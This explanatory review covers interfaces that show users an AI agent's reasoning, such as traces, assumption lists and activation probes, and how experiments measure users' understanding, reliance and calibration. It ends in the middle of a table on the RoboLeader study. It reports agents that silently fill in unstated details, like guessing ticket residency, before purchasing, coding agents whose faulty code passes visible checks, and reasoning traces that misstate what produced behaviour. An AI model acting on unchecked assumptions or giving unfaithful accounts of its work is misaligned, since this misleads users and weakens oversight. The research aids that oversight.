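# Interfaces that show users an AI agent's internal reasoning, and their effects on understanding and judgment

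## What the interfaces show and what they are compared with

An explanation interface shows a user how an autonomous agent came to act as it did. An agent here is any system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model that can use a web browser and other tools. The interface may show the agent's current goals, its reasoning text, the choices it made without asking the user, or readings from inside the neural network that runs it. Researchers usually compare it with a minimal interface, which shows little or nothing beyond the agent's action or answer.

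*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who uses an agent to plan a school trip to an aquarium. The teacher asks what tickets cost for six adults and 50 children aged seven to nine, giving the ages because young visitors probably pay less. The teacher then looks through the agent's steps, confirms that the price it found matches the aquarium's website and fits the budget, and tells the agent to buy. On arrival the school owes a surcharge, because the agent had wrongly priced every pupil as a state resident.

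The price was correct for the request as the teacher had worded it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call such an answer task-valid. It was not user-valid, because it conflicted with something the teacher knew but hadn't thought to mention. They expect the problem to persist as agents improve, because an agent that always finds a task-valid answer may still miss what the user needed.

The story is invented, but real agents make this kind of choice. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) worked with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. On the Seattle Children's Museum site, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently treated the user as a Washington resident. On the Seattle Aquarium site, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, it consistently treated the user as a non-resident. The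 agent's assumption seems to have depended on the page layout.

### Five displays of one purchase

Suppose the aquarium in the story also has a residency box, and the agent ticks it. The table shows, in made-up wording, what the teacher might see on five kinds of display.

| Display | What the teacher might see | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal interface | The total for 50 children and 6 adults, and a button to buy | The agent's final message |
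| Action trace | Opened the aquarium's site; opened the ticket page; ticked "state resident"; entered 50 youth and 6 adult tickets; read the total | Software that logs each step |
| Reasoning trace | "The page asks about residency. The school is probably local, so the resident price applies." | The language model, as it works |
| List of assumptions | "Assumes that all 50 pupils live in the state" | A person or a program that goes through the run |
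| Display of activations | "State resident: 85%", beside a bar that moves during the conversation | A measuring tool applied to the network's internal numbers |

The most minimal interface shows the agent's decision with no explanation, which *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), a set of workshop proceedings, lists as level 0 of a transparency scale. Experiments rarely use so little as their comparison, and their comparison screens vary. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues showed the comparison group a robot's current status. *Agentic Path Maps* used a screen with one complete data analysis, including its rationale and code, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* compared a new design with Magentic-UI's full record of steps. A gain over a screen that already shows this much detail is a different finding from a gain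 over the decision alone.

An action trace is the record of steps an agent took, such as pages opened, tools called and files changed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records that a coding agent leaves: the plan it stated, the log of what it executed, and its closing report to the user. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software records the log, so the log can serve as a check on the other two. Products often blend these records. Magentic-UI, for instance, shows planned steps, descriptions of each action, summaries and screenshots in one long display. The teacher would find the ticked box as one line among many in such a display, with nothing to mark it as a decision.

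A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes before its answer, as the interface displays it. The user may see a shortened version. Of the 5,851 coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, only 670 contained any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which they took as a sign that the text had been summarized. The residency guess might appear in the teacher's reasoning trace, or the agent might tick the box and write nothing about it. Faithfulness is the degree to which a displayed explanation reflects what produced the behaviour. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, warned that language models describe their own reasoning unreliably, and that these descriptions are often convincing but spurious.

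A list of assumptions shows the choices that affected the result but that the user never specified. The version in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* appears beside a checklist of requirements that must hold for the answer to be right. "Fifty children aged seven to nine" would go on the checklist, and residency would go on the list of assumptions. Of the five displays, this one is designed most directly for the teacher's problem, but the teacher still has to notice the conflict and work out what the alternative would have cost. An Agentic Path Map therefore adds the paths the agent did not take, so the teacher would see the non-resident total next to the resident one. Its designers tested the idea with 48 people on data analysis tasks.

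Displaying activations requires the most tooling. Activations are the values a neural network computes as it processes an input. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes them in their raw form as "huge arrays of numbers", so they have to be translated for users. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes, small classifiers that turn a weighted sum of activations into a probability, to detect what a chatbot's network represented about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their dashboard, TalkTuner, shows each estimate with a confidence percentage, or "unknown" until the conversation holds enough information. A residency reading like the one in the table would need its own probe. A reading of 85% would show that the network represents the pupils as residents, but not that this representation made the agent tick the box.

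Other designs measure the model's own dispositions instead of what it infers about the user. The interface in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) scores six traits, including empathy and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and updates a chart at every turn, before the reply appears. Still others translate activations into sentences, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes as particularly accessible to human users. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together to do this. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is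 to the original, the better the pair scores (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*).

### Functional and structural mental models

What the teacher learns from these screens adds to their mental model, the working idea of how the agent decides that they use to explain and predict what it does. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, give the example of a novice who believes that a computer remembers typed text when someone presses "save". The belief is crude, but it lets the novice correctly predict that switching the machine off before saving will lose the work.

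The novice has a functional mental model, which covers what the system does and how to use it. A structural mental model covers how and why the system works. The teacher's functional model, which had worked well enough before, might be "I give it ages and numbers, and it finds the price on the official site". A structural model might be "when a site demands a detail I haven't given, the agent fills one in and carries on". With that model, the teacher would have known to watch for residency, and could apply the same understanding to hotel bookings and coach hire, where the missing details are different.

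Karny and colleagues argue that ordinary chat windows leave people with only functional models of the system, which cover what it does but not how it works. Because users see only messages, they reason by metaphor or credit the system with human-like agency, and they have no view of its internal structure that could correct these ideas.

Not every explanation helps users build a good structural model. Kulesza and colleagues use two terms from logic to describe what can go wrong. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the underlying system, and complete to the extent that it covers all of that system. "The agent found the youth price on the aquarium's website" is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the one thing the teacher needed. If a music recommender explains its picks with a simpler rule than the one it applies, the explanation is less sound. Soundness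 is close to faithfulness, and a very sound display can still tell the user very little.

### The SAT model

The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model classifies the information a display might show about an agent. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory for people who supervise autonomous vehicles, and described it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. It builds on an older account of how people keep track of a changing situation: they perceive its elements, understand what the elements mean together, and project what will happen next. The model lists the information about an agent that would support each of these.

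- Level 1 is the agent's current actions and plans, including its state and its goals. On a map this might be a dashed line for a proposed route, which turns solid once the operator confirms it.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind the plan and the constraints the agent took into account. One design draws vehicles larger if they can reach the target sooner and more or less opaque according to how well they suit the task. The operator can then see why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle.
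- Level 3 is the projected outcome: predicted consequences, the chance of success, and how uncertain those predictions are.

For the school trip, level 1 would be the purchase of 50 youth and 6 adult tickets. Level 2 would add that the agent applied the resident price because the site asked about residency and the request gave no address. Level 3 might add that the aquarium will charge more at the door for any pupil from out of state. The model describes what information to show but not in what format, so a reasoning trace could contain all three levels or none.

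The levels are separate kinds of information, and a display need not include them all. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result, levels 1 and 3. A later paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), explicitly describes the levels as independent and extends the model so that information also flows from the person to the agent. Experiments have still tended to add the levels cumulatively. Boyce and colleagues built one display with status, one with status and reasoning, and one with status, reasoning and projections. That design can test the effect of adding projections to a display that already shows reasoning, but not the effect of showing projections without reasoning.

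Level numbers do not always match across papers. In *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, level 1 is the input as the agent perceives it, so "Pupils: state residents" could appear there as a plain fact. In the SAT model, it fits more naturally among the constraints of level 2.

### The case for showing reasoning, and the case against

Supporters of fuller displays argue that people cannot fix a problem they have not found. Magentic-UI lets users edit the plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observe that these controls all depend on the user first recognising that something is wrong. A display of reasoning should help users find problems, predict what the agent will do next and decide whether to step in. The 2018 SAT paper describes an agent that plans around three constraints. An operator who can see them, and who has intelligence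 reports that the agent lacks, may know that one no longer matters and tell the agent to ignore it. If the constraints are not displayed, the operator may never realise that the plan could be better.

A complex task contains many open choices, and people delegate partly so that they can walk away. Showing the choices afterwards lets the agent finish its run without stopping to ask the user about each one.

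These interfaces don't have to make people trust the agent more. In the original SAT report, Chen and colleagues aim for trust that matches the agent's reliability, so they expect someone who sees more of an unreliable agent to trust it less.

However, users have to read and interpret whatever the display adds, and both Army reports predicted that workload would rise with the amount of information. If checking the ticket price takes longer than looking it up, the agent hasn't saved any time. The extra information may also be redundant in very familiar tasks. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025), which applies transparency levels to current agents, suggests that experienced users can infer what an agent intends from minimal cues. Displays can also be distracting. TalkTuner's designers explicitly aimed to keep the dashboard from distracting people from the chat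 or making them uncomfortable, and Karny and colleagues included only six traits to avoid overwhelming their users.

The more troubling objection is that seeing an agent's reasoning can persuade people to trust a result they shouldn't, because the steps look sensible. The teacher checked the agent's steps and saw the official website, the right ages and the right number of tickets, which may well have made the purchase feel safer. If showing reasoning helps people judge, they should accept more of an agent's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, but if it mostly persuades them, they should accept more of both.

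## How understanding, accuracy and consistency are measured

Researchers measure people's understanding of how an agent works separately from the accuracy of their verdicts on its output, because a display can improve one without improving the other much. They also need to examine each scenario individually, because a display that helps on average can still do harm in some cases.

### Understanding

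The most direct way to test a user's mental model of an agent is to describe a new situation and ask the user to predict what the agent will do. For example, the teacher planning the school trip might be told that a hotel's booking form includes a question about loyalty scheme membership, which the teacher's request didn't mention. The teacher then predicts whether the agent will stop and ask, leave the box empty, or fill in a guess. The score is the share of predictions that match the agent's behaviour. It means little without a baseline, because if the agent guesses nine times out of ten, someone who always answers "it will guess" scores 90%.

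Comprehension questions test whether users know what drives a system's behaviour. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) combined them with prediction questions in a 12-question quiz about a university admissions algorithm. The same kinds of question work for agents, although this algorithm is a classifier that makes one decision at a time.

- Five questions asked for a prediction, such as how the algorithm would grade a given applicant.
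- Four asked which of several changes, such as a higher verbal or a higher quantitative test score, would help an applicant most.
- Three asked how the decision would respond if an attribute with a hidden name went up.

The names are hidden so that people can't rely on prior knowledge. Almost everyone expects better grades to help an applicant, so a correct answer about grades might come from common sense rather than from the display.

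Self-rated understanding is much easier to collect. Cheng and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with "I understand the admission algorithm" on a seven-point scale. Among the 199 participants, those who could see how the algorithm weighted each attribute answered about one more quiz question correctly than those who could not, but they didn't rate their understanding measurably higher. Cheng and colleagues suggest that seeing the algorithm's complexity may have led people to underestimate how well they understood it.

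Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar gap with a much longer questionnaire. Their 286 participants answered commonsense questions with advice from a simulated agent, which came with one of seven kinds of explanation or none. Participants then rated the explanations on 30 items, such as whether they could follow the agent's reasoning. These ratings correlated at 0.56 with trust in the agent, but only at 0.15 with the number of questions answered correctly. A designer who chose an interface by these ratings would therefore be selecting more for trust than for accuracy.

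### Accuracy

To measure judgement, researchers usually ask people to accept or reject an agent's outputs. Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs and 80 of them are right. Someone who accepts everything unread scores 80%. Someone who checks each output, and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 16 of the 80 right ones, also scores 80%. This second person can point to the actual mistake in 12 of the 16 wrong outputs they rejected.

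| Measure | Calculation | Accepts everything | Checks each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct verdicts ÷ all outputs | 80% | 80% |
| Hit rate | Wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs | 0% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | Right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs | 0% | 20% |
| Error localisation | Wrong outputs rejected for the actual mistake ÷ all wrong outputs | 0% | 60% |
| Overreliance | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | 100% | 20% |
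| Underreliance | Right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs | 0% | 20% |

Overreliance is P(accept | wrong), which equals one minus the hit rate. Underreliance is P(reject | right), which is the same as the false-alarm rate. An experiment needs one measure from each pair, but many report less. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found that 16 reported accuracy and 13 reported overreliance, but only 8 reported underreliance. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some studies report only whether people do better with the AI than alone.

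Signal detection theory combines the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F into two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they want before rejecting an output, so a lower value means they are more suspicious. The checker in the table has a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of 0.

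The formulas do not work for the person who accepted everything, because z(0) is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds half a case to each count, so that H becomes (hits + 0.5) ÷ (wrong outputs + 1). But for someone who accepted all 100 outputs, this gives a d′ of about 0.5 because there were fewer wrong outputs than right ones, even though the person did not distinguish between them. That is one reason to follow the paper's advice and estimate sensitivity over several tasks.

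The same paper warns that scoring only hits favors auditors who reject too readily. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations. The auditors caught at least 99% of the planted errors on average, whether or not the recommendation came with a detailed account of its reasoning. But as the account grew more detailed, one auditor went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, a problem that the hit rate alone would have missed. The auditors named the requirement that the recommendation broke in 98% of their catches, so they were not simply rejecting at random. People may react to detail differently. Comparing papers also requires checking how each defines its terms, because *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Swapping the labels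 leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

Studies can also use different denominators to calculate overreliance. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. A researcher can then leave out the cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake, since the advice may have had no influence there. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) takes this approach by defining reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from their own.

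Suppose an AI gets 20 yes-or-no questions wrong. One person initially gives the same wrong answer on 8 of them and disagrees on the other 12, then switches to the AI's answer on 3 of those 12. They have accepted 11 of the 20 wrong answers, an overreliance of 55%. Counting only the disagreements gives 3 out of 12, or 25%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis print divides by all disagreements, including those where the AI was right. If the person also disagreed with 28 correct answers, the figure would be 3 out of 40, or 7.5%.

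Two other ratios keep the cases apart:

- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which they kept their answer, here 9 out of 12.
- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which they switched.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that both measures would ideally equal 1. For numerical estimates, some researchers use Weight of Advice, which measures how far people move towards the advice. All these versions are hard to apply to agents because someone who has delegated a task often has no first answer to compare with the agent's. The natural choice is therefore the plain P(accept | wrong), the probability that a person accepts the agent's answer when it is wrong.

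### Confidence

Calibration is how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. The Brier score measures it from stated probabilities:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

For each of N verdicts, pᵢ is the person's stated probability that the verdict is right, and oᵢ is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who is right 75% of the time scores 0.21 by always saying "90% sure", 0.19 by always saying "75% sure", and 0.25 by always saying "50% sure". The score also improves when people are surer of their right verdicts than of their wrong ones, so it measures more than calibration.

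Many experiments collect ratings that can't go into this formula, since 4 out of 5 on a confidence scale doesn't mean 80%. Such ratings can still show whether people are less confident when they are wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. In 34 of the 43 cases where people failed to fix such a fault, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault.

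An increase in confidence can make users' calibration worse. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested their display of requirements and assumptions, users became more confident with no meaningful change in accuracy. For users who were already overconfident, this widens the gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Consistency across scenarios

Suppose that a large number of people judge an agent in four scenarios, some with an explanation interface and some with a minimal one.

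| Scenario | Explanation interface | Minimal interface | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 72% | +23 |
| B | 90% | 70% | +20 |
| C | 60% | 69% | −9 |
| D | 55% | 69% | −14 |
| Mean | 75% | 70% | +5 |
| Standard deviation (SD) | 17.7 | 1.2 | |

People were more accurate on average with the explanation interface, but it made them less accurate in half the scenarios. Which interface is better depends on the use. A user who can't tell in advance which kind of scenario they face, and for whom one bad mistake could do serious harm, might reasonably prefer the one with a steady 70%. Consistency isn't enough by itself, though, since people who answered by tossing a coin would consistently score about 50%.

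The raw standard deviation has a weakness. If only 12 people judge each scenario and the true accuracy is 70% everywhere, chance alone will typically move each result by about 13 points. A mixed model separates this noise from real differences:

logit P(correct) = b₀ + b₁T + u_person + v_scenario + w_scenario·T

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct verdict. T is 1 for the explanation interface and 0 for the minimal one, so b₁ is the explanation interface's average benefit. Each person has a level of skill, u, and each scenario has a level of easiness, v. The last term, w, is the extra benefit or harm from the interface in that scenario. The model treats u, v and w as random draws that average zero, and estimates how widely each varies. If w hardly varies, the interface helps by about the same amount in every scenario.

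In the example, b₁ is about 0.6 and the standard deviation of w is about 1.1. If new scenarios varied in the same way, the interface would lower accuracy in roughly three out of ten of them. That estimate is very rough because there are only four scenarios, and recruiting more people wouldn't fix it. Even if the percentages were measured perfectly, the five-point gain would have a standard error of almost ten points as an estimate for new scenarios. A model without w leaves out this uncertainty because it treats the benefit as the same in every scenario.

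Real scenarios can differ by even more than this. Each of the six programming tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had one hidden fault, which 11 or 12 people had the chance to find. In a task about merging class times, the code wrongly joined classes that ran back to back, and 1 of 12 people fixed it. In a billing task, the code ignored refunds, and 9 of 12 fixed it. The groups were small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5 on all six tasks, and nothing in the pilot tests had suggested that the faults differed so much in difficulty. An experimenter who used only one of these tasks could have concluded that people almost never catch an agent's hidden errors, or that they usually do, depending on the task.

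Dissanayake and colleagues' analysis allowed for differences between tasks, which v represents in the model. They tested only one interface, so their experiment can't show how w varies. Estimating w requires people to judge the same scenarios with both interfaces. If each interface has its own scenarios, we can't tell whether people did better because the display helped or because the scenarios were easier.

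### Separating the explanation from everything else

An explanation interface often gives people more information and leads them to spend longer on the task, and either could improve their scores. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, some people could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while others browsed a fixed set of profiles. The interactive group answered about two more of the 12 questions correctly. But they could also examine combinations that the others never saw, and they spent almost five minutes longer on the task, so the gain might have come from the control, the extra information or the extra time.

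Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tried to isolate the effect of user control over explanations. They asked 64 students to work out which of five unnamed features drove a classifier's decision. The explanations were counterfactuals, which are small changes to a case that would have reversed the decision. Students had 30 minutes and could generate as many sets of counterfactuals as they liked. One group used fixed settings, another had settings that the system varied at random, and a third could choose which features the counterfactuals should change or leave alone.

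Letting users control the settings didn't improve their understanding. Average quiz scores were 7.7 out of 10 with fixed settings, 7.7 with random settings and 7.4 with user control. Participants rated their own understanding highest with fixed settings, at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 3.1 with user control. Those who had control also reported the most frustration and mental effort.

This makes it more plausible that information or time explains part of the earlier gain, but doesn't prove it. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect a difference between two groups only if it was around 1.4 points or more. Scores were also fairly high in every group, which left less room for improvement. And although everyone could request the same amount of information, the people with control selected cases and generated counterfactuals about twice as often as those with fixed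 settings.

If a display is meant to help people check an agent quickly, an experiment that gives everyone a fixed 30 minutes can't measure whether it does. Researchers can instead let people stop when they like and report both time and accuracy.

### Placebic explanations

Even when the information and the time are equal, the presence of an explanation may itself affect people. Researchers can control for this with a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but gives the reader no new information. For the aquarium tickets, it might read "The agent considered the ticket types and selected the price that applied." The idea goes back to experiments in the 1970s by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept nearly empty reasons for small requests.

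In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared placebic explanations with useful ones, which they call actionable. Their 189 participants practised choosing the best age for a person to start claiming US Social Security, given that person's expected lifespan, benefits and marital status. After each attempt, everyone saw the right answer. One group saw no explanation. A second saw a placebic one, for instance that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. A third saw an actionable one, for instance that this person has a long lifespan, so waiting brings larger monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without explanations.

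Participants given actionable explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 2.9 years for those given no explanation and 3.1 for those given placebic explanations. The actionable group's errors were significantly smaller than the placebic group's (p = 0.0025), but not significantly smaller than those of the group with no explanation (p = 0.07). When Shymanski and colleagues compared the bonuses people earned, the difference between the actionable and no-explanation groups was significant (p = 0.04). The bonuses were based on the same answers, but every miss of four years or more earned the same bonus, so whether the difference was significant depended partly on the scoring rule.

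People were about equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were placebic or actionable. Because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two groups are the same, Shymanski and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether any gap is smaller than a chosen margin. With a margin of half a point on a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the agent narrowly met the criterion for equivalence (p = 0.048), so it would not have shown which explanations taught people something. Ratings of the practice session and of how much the explanations had helped showed neither a difference nor equivalence.

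Shymanski and colleagues note that very few studies include a placebic group, which gets explanations that convey no useful information. Without such a group, an experiment that finds higher trust or satisfaction can't show whether people responded to the explanation's content or just to having an explanation.

### Choosing the errors

Researchers need wrong outputs to measure a hit rate, and they usually create them. In Silva and colleagues' experiment, the agent gave everyone wrong advice on the same 5 of the 14 main questions, with explanations the researchers had written to support the wrong answers. Using the same errors for everyone makes participants easy to compare. But with only five errors, each one moves a person's hit rate by 20 percentage points, and invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a real agent makes.

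Frequent errors also make participants more wary. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the agent's code was faulty in four of the six tasks, and participants saw their results halfway through. They fixed 28% of the hidden faults before seeing the results and 51% afterwards. One participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may explain some of the improvement, but people who expect traps do not behave like ordinary users.

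People may become less vigilant again after even a short run of correct work. When a hidden fault came right after an obvious failure, people fixed 12 of 24 such faults. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, experiments with many errors will overestimate how well people supervise a reliable agent.

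Using an agent's own mistakes would be more realistic, but a good agent makes few. If the agent is right 95% of the time, a participant would have to review about 400 outputs to see 20 wrong ones.

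## Displaying the decision procedure of robots and planning agents

Many robots run on goals, rules or plans that engineers have written in advance. A display can show these directly, without a second program to infer the robot's reasons. The classic experiments on these displays date from the 2010s, before language models became the usual basis for agents. These experiments test what people gain from an accurate account of an agent's decisions.

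### From the planner to the screen

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested a live display of the R5 robot's decisions at the University of Bath. The R5 is a small, cheap robot on tracks that searches a space for people. Its reactive planner is a program that chooses among a fixed set of goals, called drives, in response to the latest sensor readings. Each drive has a priority and a releaser, the condition that must hold before the drive can take control.

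| Drive, highest priority first | Releaser | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | The robot is close to an obstacle and is not busy confirming a person | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, perhaps because the robot is stuck | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
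| Detect Human | Its sensor picks up heat, with an obstacle ahead and some distance covered since the last detection | Moves and flashes coloured lights so that the person will move and confirm the reading |
| Emergency Avoid | Infrared sensors on its corners detect something nearby | Reverses a little and turns |
| Roam | The robot is awake | Explores, steering around obstacles |

Suppose the R5 is roaming around its pen and comes too close to a bucket.

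1. The corner sensors pick up infrared light reflected from the bucket, which satisfies the releaser for Emergency Avoid.
2. Emergency Avoid outranks Roam, so the planner interrupts Roam.
3. The planner runs the steps stored under Emergency Avoid. The robot backs away and turns towards whichever side seems less blocked.
4. Once the sensors are clear, Roam takes over again.

Sleep works slightly differently because its priority starts very low and rises steadily until the robot has slept. The robot sleeps only beside an obstacle, so that nobody trips over it.

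As the planner runs, it reports its sensor activity and whether each part of the plan has started, succeeded, failed or met an error, or is still in progress. The robot sends these reports over WiFi as lines of text timestamped in milliseconds. A program called ABOD3 draws the plan as a tree and uses the feed to light up the active parts. Another paper, *Improving Robot Transparency* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019), explains that a part glows more brightly the more often the planner has recently called it, and then dims. In the bucket example, a viewer would see Emergency Avoid light up and then fade.

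The feed comes from the planner that controls the robot, so the display is about as faithful as a display can be. It shows that Emergency Avoid is running, but viewers have to connect this with the bucket themselves, so the explanation is incomplete.

### Watching the robot with and without the display

In the first Bath experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the R5 in its pen as it encountered various objects and a researcher. Some saw only the robot, while others also saw the ABOD3 display, with most of the plan's lower branches hidden. In the second experiment, 55 adults at a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes. The researchers switched a monitor beside the robot on for some periods and off for others.

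Everyone then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the researcher was doing. A marker who didn't know each person's group scored each answer 0, 1 or 2.

| | Video, robot only (22 people) | Video, with display (23) | In person, robot only (28) | In person, with display (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mental-model score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
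| Said they understood the robot's aim | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Average rating of its intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display raised mental-model scores by more than 80% in both experiments (p = 0.0065 on video and p = 0.0013 in person). The video scores are out of 6. Wortham and colleagues give the same maximum for the in-person scores, but that experiment included a fourth question, so the true maximum may have been 8.

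Many people who saw the display still misunderstood the robot. Some thought it was mapping the room or looking for certain colours, and one wondered whether it was about to throw something into the bucket. Scores also varied more with the display, which suggests it helped some people far more than others.

Part of the gain may have come simply from reading the labels. A viewer who saw the words "Detect Human" light up on the screen could explain the flashing lights without understanding how the drives compete. The labels did not always help. The display lit up "Sleep" whenever the robot shut down, but only one person who saw the display on video gave this as the reason the robot stopped. The researchers reworded this ambiguous question for the in-person experiment, but still only six people answered it correctly. Nobody had to predict what the robot would do in a new situation, which would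 have tested understanding more directly.

Wortham and colleagues expected that people who saw the robot's decision procedure would be less inclined to describe the robot in human terms. Among people who watched the robot on video, however, those who saw the procedure were more likely to say the robot was "thinking" (p = 0.050). The researchers suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy, so the number of steps involved may have surprised them.

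This result has not held up well. The difference was much smaller in person and not significant (p = 0.50). In a later study of 45 people, Rotsidis and colleagues tested a phone app that showed the display beside the robot in the camera's view. They found no sign that it made people more likely to say that the robot was thinking (p = 0.88). They reported that people with the app were more willing to trust such a robot in their home (p = 0.04), but the paper labels its two groups inconsistently, which leaves some doubt about its comparisons.

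The display can be spoken instead of visual. *Robot transparency* (2017), by Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, reports that people also understood a robot significantly better when it spoke about what it was doing.

### How much of the procedure to show

The Bath researchers hid the lower branches of the plan to keep the display readable. In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues had already studied how much to show users, with a music recommender instead of a robot. They gave 17 people explanations that varied in soundness (how truthful they were) and completeness.

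The recommender first found listeners with similar tastes and took artists from them. It then chose songs by those artists using 100 decision trees, which are branching sets of rules about features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest explanations showed a sample of these trees. Less sound ones replaced them with a single tree that approximated their choices, or with a rule about one feature. The most complete explanations added a flow chart of the whole process, a confidence percentage and a longer list of similar listeners.

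| Explanation | What happened |
|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | Three of the four best mental-model scores, and mostly high trust in the explanations |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | Mostly low mental-model scores |
| High soundness, low completeness | Some of the worst mental models, and many unanswered questions |
| Low soundness, high completeness | Second-best average mental-model score, but the three lowest trust ratings |

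Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, though they had expected the medium version to strike the best balance and the fullest one to overwhelm people. People who saw the detailed trees without the flow chart spent their effort on the trees and struggled to see how the system worked overall. Oversimplifying caused a different problem, leaving one participant unable to see why the system kept returning to loudness to explain the choice.

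Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. They offer some support for the Bath design, which left out detail but showed all six drives. A display that showed only the active drive would be just as sound, but viewers would not learn what else the robot might do.

Even a complete explanation can fail if people don't realise that it is complete. Everyone in the study had a full list of the features the recommender could use, but they all assumed at some point that it had other information, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

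### RoboLeader and the wrong detours

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory in which participants had to judge whether an agent was right, unlike the people watching the R5. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles with the help of RoboLeader, an agent that suggested a detour whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard. They accepted or rejected each suggestion while also watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from a commander.

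Over three missions, RoboLeader made 18 suggestions, of which 6 were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from the commander's messages, such as a report that a hazard had cleared. The researchers measured complacency by how many wrong suggestions participants accepted.

Each participant used one of three versions of RoboLeader:

- **Notice only:** it recommended a change of route without giving a reason.
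- **Reason:** it added the hazard behind the recommendation, such as a possible roadside bomb.
- **Reason and age:** it also stated how old the report of the hazard was, such as one, four or six hours.

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the current route but not on the detour. In the second, it showed hazards on both, and RoboLeader gave longer reasons that listed each hazard and its weight. Each experiment had 60 participants, 20 for each version. The table converts their average scores into percentages. The values of d′, which measures how well people tell wrong suggestions from right ones, are rough calculations from those averages.

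| | Notice only | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards shown on current route** | | | |
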